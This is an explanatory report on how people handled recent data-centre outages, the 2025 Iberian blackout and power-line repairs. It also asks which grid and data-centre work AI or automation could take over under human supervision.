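Microsoft first blamed the size of the night team, which it raised from three to seven. It later blamed the order in which the team had restarted the chillers, and its new procedure starts with the buildings that produce the most heat. A simplified example shows why either change could have helped. Suppose each restart takes ten minutes, including the walk, and the water gets too hot after an hour. One team can restart six of the 13 chillers in time, two teams can restart 12, and three teams can restart all 13. But the two halls needed only four working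 chillers and already had one, so one team could have made them safe in half an hour by going there first. The other halls would have had to wait, which is acceptable if they heat up more slowly.

Michael Hughes, who runs Microsoft's data centers in the Asia-Pacific region, said the software should have restarted the chillers automatically, and Microsoft has since updated it. John Booth of Carbon3IT thinks the dip should have triggered the backup generators, and he sees a basic design flaw in the fact that it didn't. But generators take several seconds to start, and a voltage dip can be over in a fraction of a second, so the chillers' controls would need battery power to keep running through one.

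The heat also damaged storage hardware, which led to a second round of work by hand. The storage servers were offline, so their diagnostic software couldn't identify the faulty parts. Technicians removed and reseated components one by one until they found which ones kept each server from starting. They replaced several, and temporarily put some faulty ones back to recover the remaining data. Meta is trying to get robots to reseat components in Ohio, but here the technicians also had to work out which component was at fault.

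Other delays came from problems that engineers could have dealt with remotely. A cluster with more than 250,000 databases failed, and Microsoft had no well-tested tools for moving databases out of a cluster in that condition, which soon became the biggest obstacle to recovery. A program also wrongly marked healthy servers as unhealthy.

### Facebook's lost remote access

On October 4, 2021, Facebook (now Meta) needed people at its data centers even though no hardware had broken. According to Facebook (2021), an engineer ran a command during routine maintenance to measure the spare capacity of its global network, and the command disconnected all its data centers from each other. A program that checks such commands should have stopped it but had a bug.

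The disconnection then affected Facebook's name servers, which run at the company's smaller sites and translate a web address into the numerical address of a machine. These servers stop announcing their location to the rest of the internet if they can't reach the main data centers, since that can indicate a faulty connection. All of them stopped at once, so nobody could reach them, although they were still working.

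Facebook's engineers lost their normal remote access, and the separate emergency network was down too. Many of their diagnostic tools also depended on the name servers. Facebook had to send engineers to the data centers to find the fault and restart the systems. Security measures slowed them down because the buildings are hard to enter and the routers are hard to modify even with physical access. Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* adds that the access systems were down.

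Once the network was back, engineers had to restore the services gradually. Power use at individual data centers had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden rise could have overloaded the electrical equipment. Facebook had practiced for this in drills that take a whole region offline, though it had never simulated the loss of the entire network.

In Sydney, someone had to restart a machine in person, while Facebook had to send people because no signal could get through. A robot in Facebook's building would not have helped if its operator had to reach it over the same network, but a fully independent emergency network might have made the trip unnecessary. Facebook still considered its strict security worth the slower recovery. An operator that wants to run a site unattended would have to weigh this differently, because any remote connection it adds for emergencies could also let an attacker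 in.

### Amazon in Northern Virginia

On May 7, 2026, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data center in Northern Virginia overheated. Some equipment lost power, and servers shut down to prevent damage. CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’* attributes the overheating to a cooling failure and reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had problems for about seven hours.

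AWS shifted traffic for most services to its other data centers, which its engineers can do remotely. It also spent more than a day bringing extra cooling capacity online and restarting racks in stages, according to the status updates collected in IsDown's *Increased Error Rate and Latency* (2026). AWS did not disclose who worked on the cooling, or where. People probably had to go to the equipment, but the updates don't prove it. AWS publishes a detailed summary after its most serious outages, but as of mid-July it had not listed one for this outage.

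The work may have resembled that in an earlier AWS outage, in Tokyo in 2019, when a bug knocked out the cooling control system (The Stack, 2026). The cooling should then have gone to maximum, but in one data center it shut down, and an emergency mode for blowing out hot air also failed. Engineers had to check the equipment piece by piece, set it to maximum cooling and reset some controllers that had stopped responding. They presumably did most of this at the equipment, since the control system was down.

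### Google Cloud in the Netherlands

On July 15, 2026, a 3-millisecond voltage drop started an outage at a Dutch data center where Google Cloud rents space. According to Google Cloud (2026), the site has two independent power feeds, A and B, each with a diesel rotary UPS, which keeps the power on with a spinning mass until its diesel engine takes over. The drop tripped the breakers on both feeds. The backup for feed B worked, but the one for feed A failed because of faulty electrical components.

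Three rows of servers then had to switch from feed A to feed B. Two did, but the third overloaded a breaker and lost all power, apparently because its installed load didn't match the plan.

The cooling failed separately. The chillers still had power, but their controller had gone offline and didn't restart the water pumps, so the chillers shut down for lack of flow. The backup was unavailable because of construction work, and the hall reached 44 °C.

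Some of the recovery clearly took place on site:

- The facility's staff connected a portable UPS to the chiller controllers so that they wouldn't lose power again.
- They checked two power panels before switching them back on and reset the tripped breakers.
- More than six hours after the voltage drop, a technician arrived to restart the console servers, small computers that give engineers a way into network equipment when the normal route is down. This took half an hour.

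The staff also restored the water flow by switching the pumps from automatic to "hand" mode. This mode is usually set with a switch on the pump's control panel, so someone on site probably did it, though Google doesn't specify this. Engineers could shut down most of the overheating machines remotely, but only those they could still connect to. Field engineers and remote teams then shared the work of restarting the servers and network, so it is unclear which restarts were done on site.

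### Nebius after a storm

Nebius's *Incident post-mortem analysis* (2026) describes a cooling failure in us-central1, a region that the Amsterdam GPU rental company runs in another operator's building. On August 19, 2026, a storm disabled the building management system and stopped the chilled water. The same system was supposed to report such failures, so neither company received an alarm from the building. Nebius's dashboards showed the temperature rising after about 45 minutes, but nobody had set an alarm for it. The engineers on call learned of the problem an hour later, when components began to overheat.

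The building operator's engineers confirmed the cause on site and switched the cooling to a manual bypass so it could run without the building management system. Staff opened the rear doors of the racks to let heat out. The air entering the servers peaked at 58.5 °C. The racks that had lost power came back within about four hours of the storm.

Nearly everything after that was manual work on software. About a third of the region's virtual machines (programs that each behave like a separate computer) had gone down. The recovery software tried to restart each of them once, and about two-thirds of the attempts failed, mostly because the storage system still listed their disks as attached to servers that had lost power. The software also limited how many machines it restarted at a time. That limit is sensible when one server fails, but it slowed the recovery of a whole region, and engineers had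 to raise it manually.

A bug caused the longest delay. It left hundreds of restarted control machines without the disks that held their data, so the customer systems they managed stayed down. Engineers found the bug almost ten hours after the storm. Their fix, a controlled stop and restart, reduced the number of unreachable systems from 55 to 8 in about 20 minutes. For this work, the engineers had to know the software but didn't have to be near the racks. Some hardware needed individual repair, which took several more days.

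In Sydney, the Netherlands and the Nebius building, the chillers seem to have been in working order, but their controls had failed and people bypassed those controls. Better controls could therefore eliminate much of this emergency work, but operators seem slow to learn from each other. Google's pumps didn't restart in 2026 for nearly the same reason as Microsoft's in 2023.

### One or two hours to act

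The companies' timelines show how long staff had to act. All times in the table start from the voltage dip, the storm or, for AWS, the first failures.

| Outage | First servers affected by heat | Temperature back to normal | Nearly all services back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Sydney | 1 h 50 min | 5 h | 14 h (the last after 4.5 days) |
| AWS, Northern Virginia | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 30 h at most |
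| Google Cloud, Netherlands | 1 h 10 min | 5 h | 16 h |
| Nebius, us-central1 | 1 h 10 min | 6 h | 24 h |

The 30-hour figure for AWS comes from *Performance Degradation in AWS US-EAST-1 (AZ use1-az4)* (2026), a notice by Couchbase, a database company that uses AWS. A small number of machines were still impaired after 30 hours.

In emergencies, many data centers rely on outside contractors, who typically promise to respond within four hours, according to Data Center Dynamics. In each case with a known timeline, contractors who took four hours would have arrived long after the first servers failed. An unattended site could still avoid damage by shutting down its servers early, and Google is working on a faster automatic shutdown. An early shutdown makes an outage certain, so it suits a training run that can resume from a saved state better than a bank's payment system.

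Liquid-cooled AI racks can overheat within about a minute of a pump failure, so even a technician in the next room may arrive too late.

In all three outages, restoring services took much longer than restoring normal temperatures. More people on site would have shortened only part of the delay.

### What Uptime's surveys measure

Five well-documented outages are a poor sample, since companies publish long reports mainly about failures that customers noticed. For a broader view, Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) combine two surveys in the Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026*, one of more than 800 data center operators in spring 2025 and one of more than 450 operators and 500 suppliers in February and March 2026. They also track outages reported in the news but consider those data poor.

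Half of the operators in the 2025 survey reported an outage with a noticeable impact in the previous three years. Power problems were the main cause of the most recent outage in 45% of cases, down from 54% a year earlier. Only 96 operators answered that question, so the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, and the drop may be due to chance. Network problems were the most common cause of IT service failures in general, including those that start outside the data center.

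Of 220 respondents, 92% said human error had been at least a minor contributor to at least one significant outage in the past three years, and roughly 30% called it a major contributor. An operator with five outages, only one of which involved a mistake, would count toward the 92%, so the survey doesn't support Donnellan and colleagues' conclusion that people contribute to nine out of ten outages. Uptime's older estimate, that human error plays some part in two-thirds to four-fifths of major outages, is probably a better guide.

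In the 2025 survey, 87% of 98 operators with a recent outage thought better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it. Hindsight probably inflates that figure. Uptime doesn't treat human error as a root cause, because it's often impossible to separate from technical faults. If a generator doesn't start because a technician left a valve closed, most operators would record a power failure.

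### Do people cause the outages they end?

These figures suggest that if technicians cause most outages, a data center might be more reliable without them, even with nobody there to fix it. Project Natick's servers failed less often in a sealed vessel, which supports this idea. In late 2025, a mistake during maintenance of the cooling system at a CyrusOne data center caused an 11-hour outage that disrupted trading on CME Group's exchanges. A few months earlier, a battery caught fire while workers were removing it from a South Korean government data center, and the fire permanently destroyed hundreds of terabytes of data.

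A rough calculation shows how strong the objection is. Let *h* be the share of outages that on-site staff cause, *d* the average length of an outage with staff present, and *D* the average length without them. For every 100 outages at a staffed site, the total downtime is 100*d*. Without staff there would be only 100(1 − *h*) outages, but each would last for *D*. The staff reduce total downtime if

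D/d > 1/(1 − h).

If staff caused two-thirds of outages, having them would still reduce total downtime if outages lasted more than three times as long without them. If staff caused four-fifths, outages would have to last more than five times as long. That could easily happen where a failed control system has stopped the cooling, as at Nebius, because the outage would last until somebody came. A fault that software can fix may last about as long with or without staff.

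Both values of *h* are also too high for this purpose. Uptime's estimate covers outages in which human error played any part, and many of the people involved never touch the equipment. An engineer at a keyboard gave the command that cut off Facebook, and Nebius's missing temperature alarm was an oversight in its monitoring. Removing the technicians from the site would not prevent either mistake. It would also end the routine maintenance that prevents other outages, unless machines took it over.

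The objection is more persuasive as an argument about which work people should do. Failure to follow procedures is still the most common form of human error in Uptime's survey, so an operator could leave routine switching to software and keep a small team ready for emergencies. That team would get little practice, so the operator would need drills like Facebook's.

### Two days of diesel

Backup generators can power a site during a grid failure only until their fuel runs out. Operators commonly store about two days' worth of diesel, though the amount varies a lot, and longer outages require fuel deliveries.

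The amounts are large. A big diesel generator burns roughly 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour, and a tank truck holds about 30,000 liters. A data center that draws 100 MW therefore needs

100,000 kW × 24 h × 0.27 ≈ 650,000 liters a day,

or about 22 truckloads, one every 65 minutes or so. A 1 GW site would need a truck every six or seven minutes. Each truck needs a driver, and usually somebody to connect the hose and check the fuel. Automatic couplers, like those Samsung installs for chemical trucks, could take over the hose, but the fuel would still have to get there.

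A single event can cut off both grid power and fuel deliveries. During a severe winter storm in Texas in February 2021, the grid operator ordered power cuts for nearly three days, while ice made many roads dangerous. A data center that had two days of generator fuel and lost grid power throughout would have needed a delivery before the cuts ended. A regional blackout can also stop the pumps at fuel depots, and hospitals and water utilities may have priority for the available diesel.

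Donnellan and colleagues also warn that a grid failure can disrupt the diesel supply. In their 2026 survey, 65% of 310 respondents said their risk assessments covered fuel, so about a third may not have planned for this. Gas generators connected to a pipeline don't need fuel deliveries by truck, but in Texas the cold also froze gas wells, and the power cuts shut down some of the equipment that kept gas flowing.

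## Grid control rooms and the Iberian blackout of 2025

During a blackout, a data center has to run on diesel until grid operators restore the supply. At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all grid power. More than 50 million people had no electricity, according to POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, and parts of Spain waited up to 16 hours for it to return. A site with two days of diesel could have kept running throughout.

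The collapse took less than 90 seconds, too little time for anyone in a control room to stop it. During the much slower restart, operators sent thousands of commands remotely, and crews drove to substations where remote control had failed.

### Control layers from milliseconds to months

Several layers of control keep a grid stable, and people do more of the work in the slower ones.

| Layer | Typical speed | Task | Who acts |
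|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relays | Milliseconds | Disconnect a faulty line, or a generator whose voltage is outside its limits | Relays alone |
| Governors | Seconds | Raise a power plant's output when frequency falls | Plant controllers alone |
| Automatic generation control (AGC) | Every few seconds | Bring frequency and exports back to target | Central software |
| Dispatch | Minutes | Decide how much each plant should produce | Software, which operators can overrule |
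| Switching and planning | Minutes to months | Connect equipment, schedule maintenance, order extra plants to run | Operators and engineers |

Engineers choose the settings of relays and governors in advance, but nobody can step in once a relay has started to act.

Frequency falls when customers draw more power than the turbines supply, because the shortfall slows the rotating generators. A plant's governor responds by raising output in proportion to the fall. With a common setting, called 5% droop, a 5% fall in frequency would raise a plant's output by its full rating. On a 50 Hz grid, a drop of 0.1 Hz (0.2%) would therefore add 12 MW at a 300 MW plant. Governors stop the fall, but they don't return the frequency to 50 Hz.

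AGC does that. Every few seconds it calculates the area control error (ACE), which measures how far a region is from meeting its own obligations. Without a small correction for metering errors, the North American formula is

ACE = (NIa − NIs) − 10B(Fa − Fs).

NIa is the region's actual net export and NIs is its scheduled net export, both in MW. Fa and Fs are the actual and scheduled frequencies. B, a negative number in MW per 0.1 Hz, sets how much the region should help when the frequency is off target, and the 10 converts B to MW per hertz.

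Suppose a region exports 980 MW instead of the scheduled 1,000, the frequency is 59.98 Hz instead of 60, and B is −50 MW per 0.1 Hz. Then

ACE = (980 − 1,000) − 10 × (−50) × (59.98 − 60) = −20 − 10 = −30 MW.

The region is exporting 20 MW less than scheduled and should be supplying another 10 MW to support the frequency, so AGC signals its plants to produce more. If the region were exporting 1,010 MW at the same frequency, its ACE would be zero because it would already be giving the right amount of support. The region that caused the shortage would then have to correct it.

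ACE has no term for voltage, however, and it was voltage that brought down the Iberian grid.

### What operators see

Control rooms rely on an energy management system (EMS). Its SCADA system collects voltages, power flows and breaker positions from substations every few seconds and sends operators' commands back to the substations.

The readings never agree perfectly, and some are missing. State estimation finds the voltages *x* across the grid that fit all of them best, by minimizing

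Σ (z_i − h_i(x))² / σ_i².

Here z_i is a reading, h_i(x) is what that meter should show if *x* were true, and σ_i is the meter's typical error. If two meters show 100 MW and 106 MW for the same flow, with typical errors of 1 MW and 2 MW, the best estimate is 101.2 MW. A reading that differs from the estimate by many times the meter's typical error probably comes from a broken meter.

Contingency analysis software simulates the loss of each major line, transformer and generator. For example, two parallel lines that can each carry 600 MW are not overloaded when both carry 400 MW, but if one fails, the other has to carry 800 MW. The software warns the operator, who can reduce the total to 600 MW beforehand. A grid with 5,000 components requires 5,000 simulations, while testing every pair would take about 12.5 million. Operators therefore prepare mainly for single failures and a few likely combinations.

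All of this depends on working software. On August 14, 2003, a bug silenced the alarms at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and its operators didn't realize it for more than an hour. In that time, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and shut down. People outside the control room phoned to report trouble, but the operators' screens looked normal. The regional coordinator's state estimator was also out of action for much of the afternoon, partly because somebody had forgotten to switch its automatic runs back on. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The official investigation found that cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time could have prevented the cascade, but FirstEnergy's operators didn't know they needed to act, although they had enough time.

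### How the voltage rose in Spain

Alternating current also carries reactive power, which does no useful work but flows back and forth between generators and the electric and magnetic fields around lines and equipment. If a grid produces more reactive power than the connected equipment absorbs, the voltage rises. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, so high voltage is a common problem on mild spring days, when demand is low.

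Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had two main ways to absorb the surplus reactive power. It could connect shunt reactors, large coils that are either fully on or fully off. It could also pay conventional power plants to run and adjust how much reactive power they absorbed as the voltage changed. Most wind and solar plants kept a fixed ratio between reactive power and output. A solar plant that absorbed 20 units of reactive power at 100 MW would absorb only 10 at 50 MW, even if the voltage was already too high. According to the Spanish government's investigation, published by the prime minister's office (La Moncloa), renewable plants had been technically able to adjust to the voltage for years, but the rules neither required nor allowed it.

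ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, convened a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators. Their presentation, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), and POWER's account of the full report give this sequence:

- **12:03–12:22 p.m.** Power swung back and forth across the grid in two episodes. Operators in Spain and France reduced exports and reconnected lines inside Spain. This calmed the swings but raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage was low during the swings.
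- **12:32:00.** Large renewable plants began to cut their output, by about 500 MW in all, and absorbed less reactive power as a result. Small rooftop solar systems also shut down. The voltage climbed.
- **12:32:57.** A relay disconnected a transformer near Granada, and with it 355 MW of generation.
- **12:33:16–12:33:18.** Plants near Badajoz with an output of 727 MW disconnected, followed by another 928 MW in several provinces. Each loss removed more equipment that absorbed reactive power, so the voltage rose further and the next plants disconnected.
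- **12:33:19–12:33:21.** The Iberian grid fell out of step with the rest of Europe, and relays opened the alternating-current lines to Morocco and France.

By then the frequency was falling fast, and automatic defenses began cutting demand. According to La Moncloa, they disconnected 2,037 MW of pumps at hydroelectric plants, and within two seconds of the first pumps stopping, the frequency had passed the last of six thresholds for cutting off customers. These defenses counter a shortage of power, but cutting demand also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. A direct-current cable kept sending about 1,000 MW to France until the voltage collapsed a few seconds later.

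The dangerous voltage was too brief to count as a voltage violation in the official classification, which requires more than 30 seconds above 1.1 times the nominal voltage. It lasted 16 seconds, according to *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the final report.

### Would faster switching have prevented it?

Only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in service at 12:32. Operators couldn't connect the rest in time because they switched each reactor by hand, presumably with a command from the control room. pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026) adds that operators had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power generators needed to absorb and the amount they were absorbing.

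An automatic controller could have connected reactors within seconds, with almost a minute left before the transformer near Granada tripped. That might have been enough if the reactors were in the right places. But a badly designed controller could also have switched them on and off half an hour earlier, as the power swung back and forth. Red Eléctrica (2025) argues that its reactors worked correctly, but that reactors, which can only be on or off, can't replace plants that adjust continuously.

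Those plants helped less than the operator had expected. Several conventional generators absorbed less than 75% of the requested reactive power at critical moments. In its press release *28 de abril, un año después* (2026), Red Eléctrica cites simulations by panel members from outside the company, in which the blackout would not have happened if these generators had absorbed more. It concludes that it was not at fault. The large utilities, which own many of the generators, blame Red Eléctrica. Their association complains that Red Eléctrica ran the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation (large machines that rotate in step with the grid), according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026). Both sides have an interest in the answer, and ENTSO-E's panel had no mandate to assign liability.

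La Moncloa's account supports part of each argument. A plant in southern Spain that was due to help control the voltage became unavailable the evening before the blackout, and Red Eléctrica didn't replace it. After the power swings, operators ordered another plant to start, but it needed an hour and a half. So the operators' best chance to prevent it probably came the day before, when they had hours to find a replacement.

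A lack of inertia does not seem to have caused the blackout, though it is a popular explanation. Inertia is the tendency of heavy rotating machines to keep turning, which slows changes in frequency. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that the Iberian grid would have fallen out of step with Europe even with much more inertia.

Spain's main response has been to automate voltage control at the power plants. *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón* (Acosta, 2026) reports that by late October 2026, renewable plants with a total capacity of 15 GW were able to adjust to a voltage target, about 46% of the 32.5 GW that could potentially do so. They do this with ordinary controllers and don't need AI. France and Italy have used automatic regional voltage control for decades.

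### Restarting two countries

A power plant needs electricity for its own pumps, fans and controls before it can produce any. After a total blackout, operators can import power from a neighboring country or use a black-start plant, which can start from batteries or a small generator. Hydroelectric plants are well suited to black starts because they need little power to open their gates.

Red Eléctrica used both methods to build small separate grids, called islands. In each one, operators energized a line, started a plant, connected some customers and repeated the process. Demand had to rise in small steps, because a large block of customers could pull down the frequency and shut the island off again. *The Iberian Peninsula Power Grid Blackout*, from the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC, describes initial steps of about 5 MW in Portugal. Operators had to match the voltages and frequencies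 of two islands before joining them.

Power from France reached the Spanish border at 12:44 p.m., 11 minutes after the collapse, and power from Morocco arrived at 1:04 p.m. The electrical island in the south failed at 2:34 p.m., and operators had to restart it. According to Power Peak Digest, Spain had eight such islands by 3:30 p.m. Operators joined most of them between about 6 and 8 p.m. and had restored around half of Spain's demand by late that evening. By 7 a.m. the next morning, they had restored 99.95%.

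Portugal had a harder start, with its two black-start plants succeeding only at 4:11 and 5:26 p.m., Spanish time, after failed attempts (ENTSO-E, 2025). A line from Spain began supplying power at 6:36 p.m. REN, the Portuguese grid operator, had 85 of its 89 substations back in service by 10:00 p.m., according to its notice *Only 4 substations to be connected at 10:00 p.m* (2025).

### Which steps needed people on site

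Red Eléctrica's teams carried out more than 7,000 switching operations by remote control. If they did all of these by 4 a.m., when the transmission grid was complete again, that was an average of seven or eight a minute. Most of the work on Spain's high-voltage grid therefore didn't require a visit to a substation. Other parts of the restart did, or probably did:

| Step | Work by remote control | Work on site |
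|---|---|---|
| Bringing in power from abroad | Operators closed the lines and agreed on amounts with their neighbors | No evidence of any |
| Starting plants | Control rooms asked for starts and set output | Probably, especially after failed attempts |
| Energizing the transmission grid | Over 7,000 operations | Probably, at a substation with a faulty breaker |
| Reconnecting customers | Normal method for high-voltage substations | Several distributors had to send crews |

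Several distributors, the companies that run the local networks, told investigators that they couldn't operate some of their substations remotely, even after power had returned there and they had permission to connect customers. Staff had to drive out and switch the equipment by hand, which slowed the recovery. The Spanish government's account doesn't give the number of visits. A substation's remote-control equipment usually runs on batteries during a blackout, so empty batteries are one plausible cause of the remote-control failures.

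Communications also failed in places. Control centers had trouble reaching the crews they had sent out, and in at least one case Red Eléctrica's control center had trouble reaching a distributor's. The companies eventually solved these problems, but until then an unattended substation would have been out of the control centers' reach.

The published version of the government's report leaves out the details of each power plant, so it's impossible to tell how often staff inside the plants had to fix something by hand. Several plants required to start by themselves couldn't keep running stably and joined only when power arrived from another island. A faulty breaker delayed one line to Portugal by about five hours. Another line was out for maintenance, so workers had to hand it back before anyone could energize it.

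Operators also had to do work that software normally does. They had to balance supply and demand in each island, with help from the plants' own governors, until Spain's shared version of AGC came back at 12:06 a.m., more than 11 hours after the blackout. The shared system had only one participant at first.

Practice might have prevented some of these problems. European rules require each black-start plant to pass a test at least every three years, but starting a plant doesn't show whether it can support an island with real customers. Spain's competition regulator has warned that the country has never fully tested its restoration process (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). A full test would require deliberately blacking out part of the country, so operators have to rely mostly on simulators and partial drills.

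### Learning agents in simulated grids

Much of a control room operator's work is choosing commands based on information on a screen, and AI systems can practice this in a simulator. Since 2019, the French grid operator RTE has organized competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. An agent receives the state of a simulated grid, typically every five minutes, and can switch lines, rearrange connections inside substations or change the output of power plants. It has to prevent overloads for as long as possible at the lowest cost. In some editions, an adversary also disconnects lines.

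The main difficulty in controlling a grid is the number of possible choices. A substation with ten connections and two busbars (the metal bars that join them) allows 2^9 = 512 arrangements, if swapping the two bars makes no difference. Ten such substations together allow more than 10^27. Successful software agents have often combined a neural network with simpler methods. These agents did nothing while the lines were comfortably below their limits. When lines neared their limits, the network proposed a short list of actions, and the agent simulated each one before choosing.

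These competitions show that software can find useful switching actions that people rarely consider, but they provide little evidence of how it would perform on a day like April 28. The simulator calculates a series of steady states and leaves out the fast changes between them, whereas the Iberian grid went from normal voltage to a blackout within the length of one five-minute simulator step. The competitions also leave out breakers that fail to close and crews who can't get a phone signal.

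A 2021 edition came closer to how a control room might use AI. The agent could raise an alarm when it predicted that it would fail, and identify the part of the grid in trouble. Each alarm used up some of a limited budget of human attention, so an agent that raised alarms too often lost points. An agent that can predict its own failures would be much easier to supervise than one that performs slightly better on average.

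### AI that advises and software that controls

Grid operators have recently used AI mostly for advice or office work. In 2025 California's grid operator prepared a pilot of Genie, a program from the supplier OATI that uses generative AI to read and summarize reports of equipment outages. The same year PJM, which runs the largest American grid, announced a partnership with Google to process new power plants' requests to connect, which is planning work with deadlines of months or years. The Dutch grid operator TenneT has developed GridOptions, which suggests ways to rearrange substations a day ahead and leaves the choice to the human operator.

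No operator of a large transmission grid appears to have announced that it lets a learning system switch lines without human approval. Within two years, Google went from using AI to recommend cooling settings in its data centers to letting it control them. But Google could return to the old cooling rules whenever the AI malfunctioned, and a mistake would have affected one building. On a grid, a wrong command can start a cascading failure within seconds.

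Closed-loop control, in which software acts without an operator's approval, is routine on the grid. Relays, governors, automatic generation control and the automatic switches on local lines all work this way. The dispute is about software that chooses among many possible actions in situations its developers didn't specify.

### Certified operators or closed loops

In North America, anyone who directs the high-voltage grid in real time needs a certificate from NERC, the organization that sets reliability standards. Operators earn it by passing an exam and keep it through continuing training. European rules also require training and certification.

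The restart is the best argument for keeping these operators. They had to work with missing data, plants that failed to start and neighboring operators who were also improvising. They could phone a plant, hear that a pump was broken and change the plan. A language model could also talk to a plant's staff, but it would need a working connection, and somebody would still have to be responsible for closing a breaker when a crew might be on the line.

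Nobody in Spain's control rooms had restarted the whole peninsula's grid before, so the operators relied on plans and training, as an AI system would. This weakens the argument for human operators based on experience. An AI system could go through far more simulated blackouts than a person could in a career, but the simulator would have to include the kind of trouble that actually occurred. Many of the Iberian problems came from equipment that didn't behave as the grid operator's models assumed.

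Speed is the strongest reason to automate more grid control. In Spain in 2025, operators had about a minute between the rise in voltage and the first major loss of generation, too little time to read an alarm, discuss it and switch several shunt reactors. In Ohio in 2003, operators had over an hour, but they were unaware of the danger because their alarms had failed. An automatic controller could have helped in Spain, but in Ohio it might have relied on the same faulty data as the operators.

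Automation also caused much of the damage in Spain. Red Eléctrica's press release cites at least nine incorrect disconnections of generation while the transmission grid's voltage was still within limits. Devices that acted in milliseconds on bad settings turned a local problem into a national one. Software that checked those settings beforehand might have corrected them, but replacing operators with faster software would not have.

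Proving that an autonomous controller is safe would take a long time. If it runs for *T* years without causing a major blackout, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*T* per year, at 95% confidence. To show that it causes fewer than one every 20 years, an operator would need to run it for about 60 years without it causing any. Thirty similar grids could collect that record in two years, but all of them would be exposed to the risk during that time. Grid operators will therefore probably start with narrow control loops, such as switching reactors within fixed voltage limits, and keep people in charge of restoration.

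### Living beside the control room in 2020

During the first wave of Covid-19, several American grid operators isolated their control-room staff. In New York, a few dozen operators and support workers volunteered to live in trailers at the control centers for weeks to avoid catching the virus. PJM also housed some of its operators on site.

The companies clearly believed they couldn't replace their control room operators at short notice. A new operator needs months of training and has to know the particular grid, so a few infections on one shift could have been serious. The operators stayed because they needed the control room's secure computers and phone links, which for good reason aren't accessible from home. They didn't have to touch the lines and power plants, which were often hundreds of kilometers away.

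A control room operator's job is easier to automate than a substation crew's, at least physically, but the financial incentive is small. If staffing one position around the clock takes five employees, a control room with eight positions needs 40 operators, perhaps for a grid that serves 20 million people. Even if software replaced all of them, the wages saved would be tiny compared with the cost of one blackout.

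## Power line repair and State Grid's robots

Grid operators can restart a country's power grid from their control rooms, but only over intact lines. Automatic switches can often send power around a broken section within a minute or two, but customers on that section must wait for a repair crew. State Grid, the state-owned company that supplies electricity to most of China, wants robots to take over part of the crews' work, but its robots seem to work mostly on intact lines, usually with a person in control.

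### Sending power around a break

Many local lines have a second source of power at the far end, behind a switch that normally stays open. Fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR) software uses these switches without waiting for a crew. If a tree falls on a line, the usual sequence is:

1. A breaker at the substation detects the surge of current and opens. It closes again shortly afterward in case the tree has fallen clear, and stays open if the fault is still there.
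2. Sensors along the line report whether the surge passed them. The fault lies between the last sensor that detected it and the first that didn't.
3. The software opens the switches on both sides of the fault.
4. It closes the breaker, which restores power between the substation and the fault.
5. It checks whether the neighboring line has enough spare capacity, then closes the switch at the far end to supply the customers beyond the fault.

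Suppose a line runs from its substation through sections A, B, C and D. Each section has 500 customers who together draw 1 MW. A switch at the end of D can connect the line to a neighboring one with 2 MW to spare. When a fault trips the breaker, all 2,000 customers lose power, and the number who get it back without a repair depends on what else has failed.

| Damage | Sections restored by switching | Customers waiting for a repair |
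|---|---|---|
| B | A, C, D | 500 |
| B, and the neighboring line has only 1 MW to spare | A, D | 1,000 |
| B and D | A | 1,500 |
| B and the neighboring line | A | 1,500 |
| The supply to both lines' substations | None | 2,000 |

In the last three cases, no working path leads to the remaining customers, so better software would not help. Section C has no power in any of these cases, even though it is undamaged.

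In 2014 the US Department of Energy reported on 266 operations of fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR) systems at five utilities over a year. The operations reduced the number of customers interrupted by up to 45% and the total minutes without power by up to 51%. During a windstorm in Chattanooga, Tennessee, in July 2012, about 80,000 customers were expected to have a long outage, and automatic switches roughly halved that number. In both cases, crews still had just as many broken lines to repair.

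### Rebuilding lines after Hurricane Helene

Hurricane Helene reached Florida on September 26, 2024, and cut off power to nearly 6 million customers in ten states. According to the utilities' trade association, at least 50,000 workers from 41 states, Washington, D.C., and Canada helped restore it. Most customers had power back within about a week, but parts of western North Carolina, where floods had washed away roads, were without it for more than two weeks. Helene also stopped the mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, a leading source of the very pure quartz used for the crucibles in which wafer makers melt silicon.

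Crews usually rebuild a damaged line in this order:

1. **Survey the damage.** Staff drive or walk along the line, and use drones or helicopters where they can't get through. They list the broken parts so that crews bring the right replacements.
2. **Clear the trees.** Workers first make sure that the wires are dead. A home generator can feed power back into a line that the utility has switched off, and a bent tree can spring back when someone cuts it.
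3. **Set the poles.** A truck drills the hole and lifts the pole into it. Workers attach the crossarms, insulators and any small transformers.
4. **String the wire.** They splice the old wire or pull in a new one, tighten it to the right tension and connect it.
5. **Re-energize the line.** The crew removes its earthing cables and confirms that everyone is clear, and then an operator closes the switch. If the breaker opens again, there is another fault to find.

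Machines already do the heaviest part of setting a pole, but people still decide where to put the truck, how to lift the pole past the remaining wires and which old parts they can reuse.

Utilities repair transmission lines and substations first, then the main local lines, and finally the connections to individual houses. The last customers therefore take far more work each. If a crew repairs a main line serving 2,000 customers in six hours, it reconnects about 333 customers per hour, but it might then spend two hours repairing the wire to a single house.

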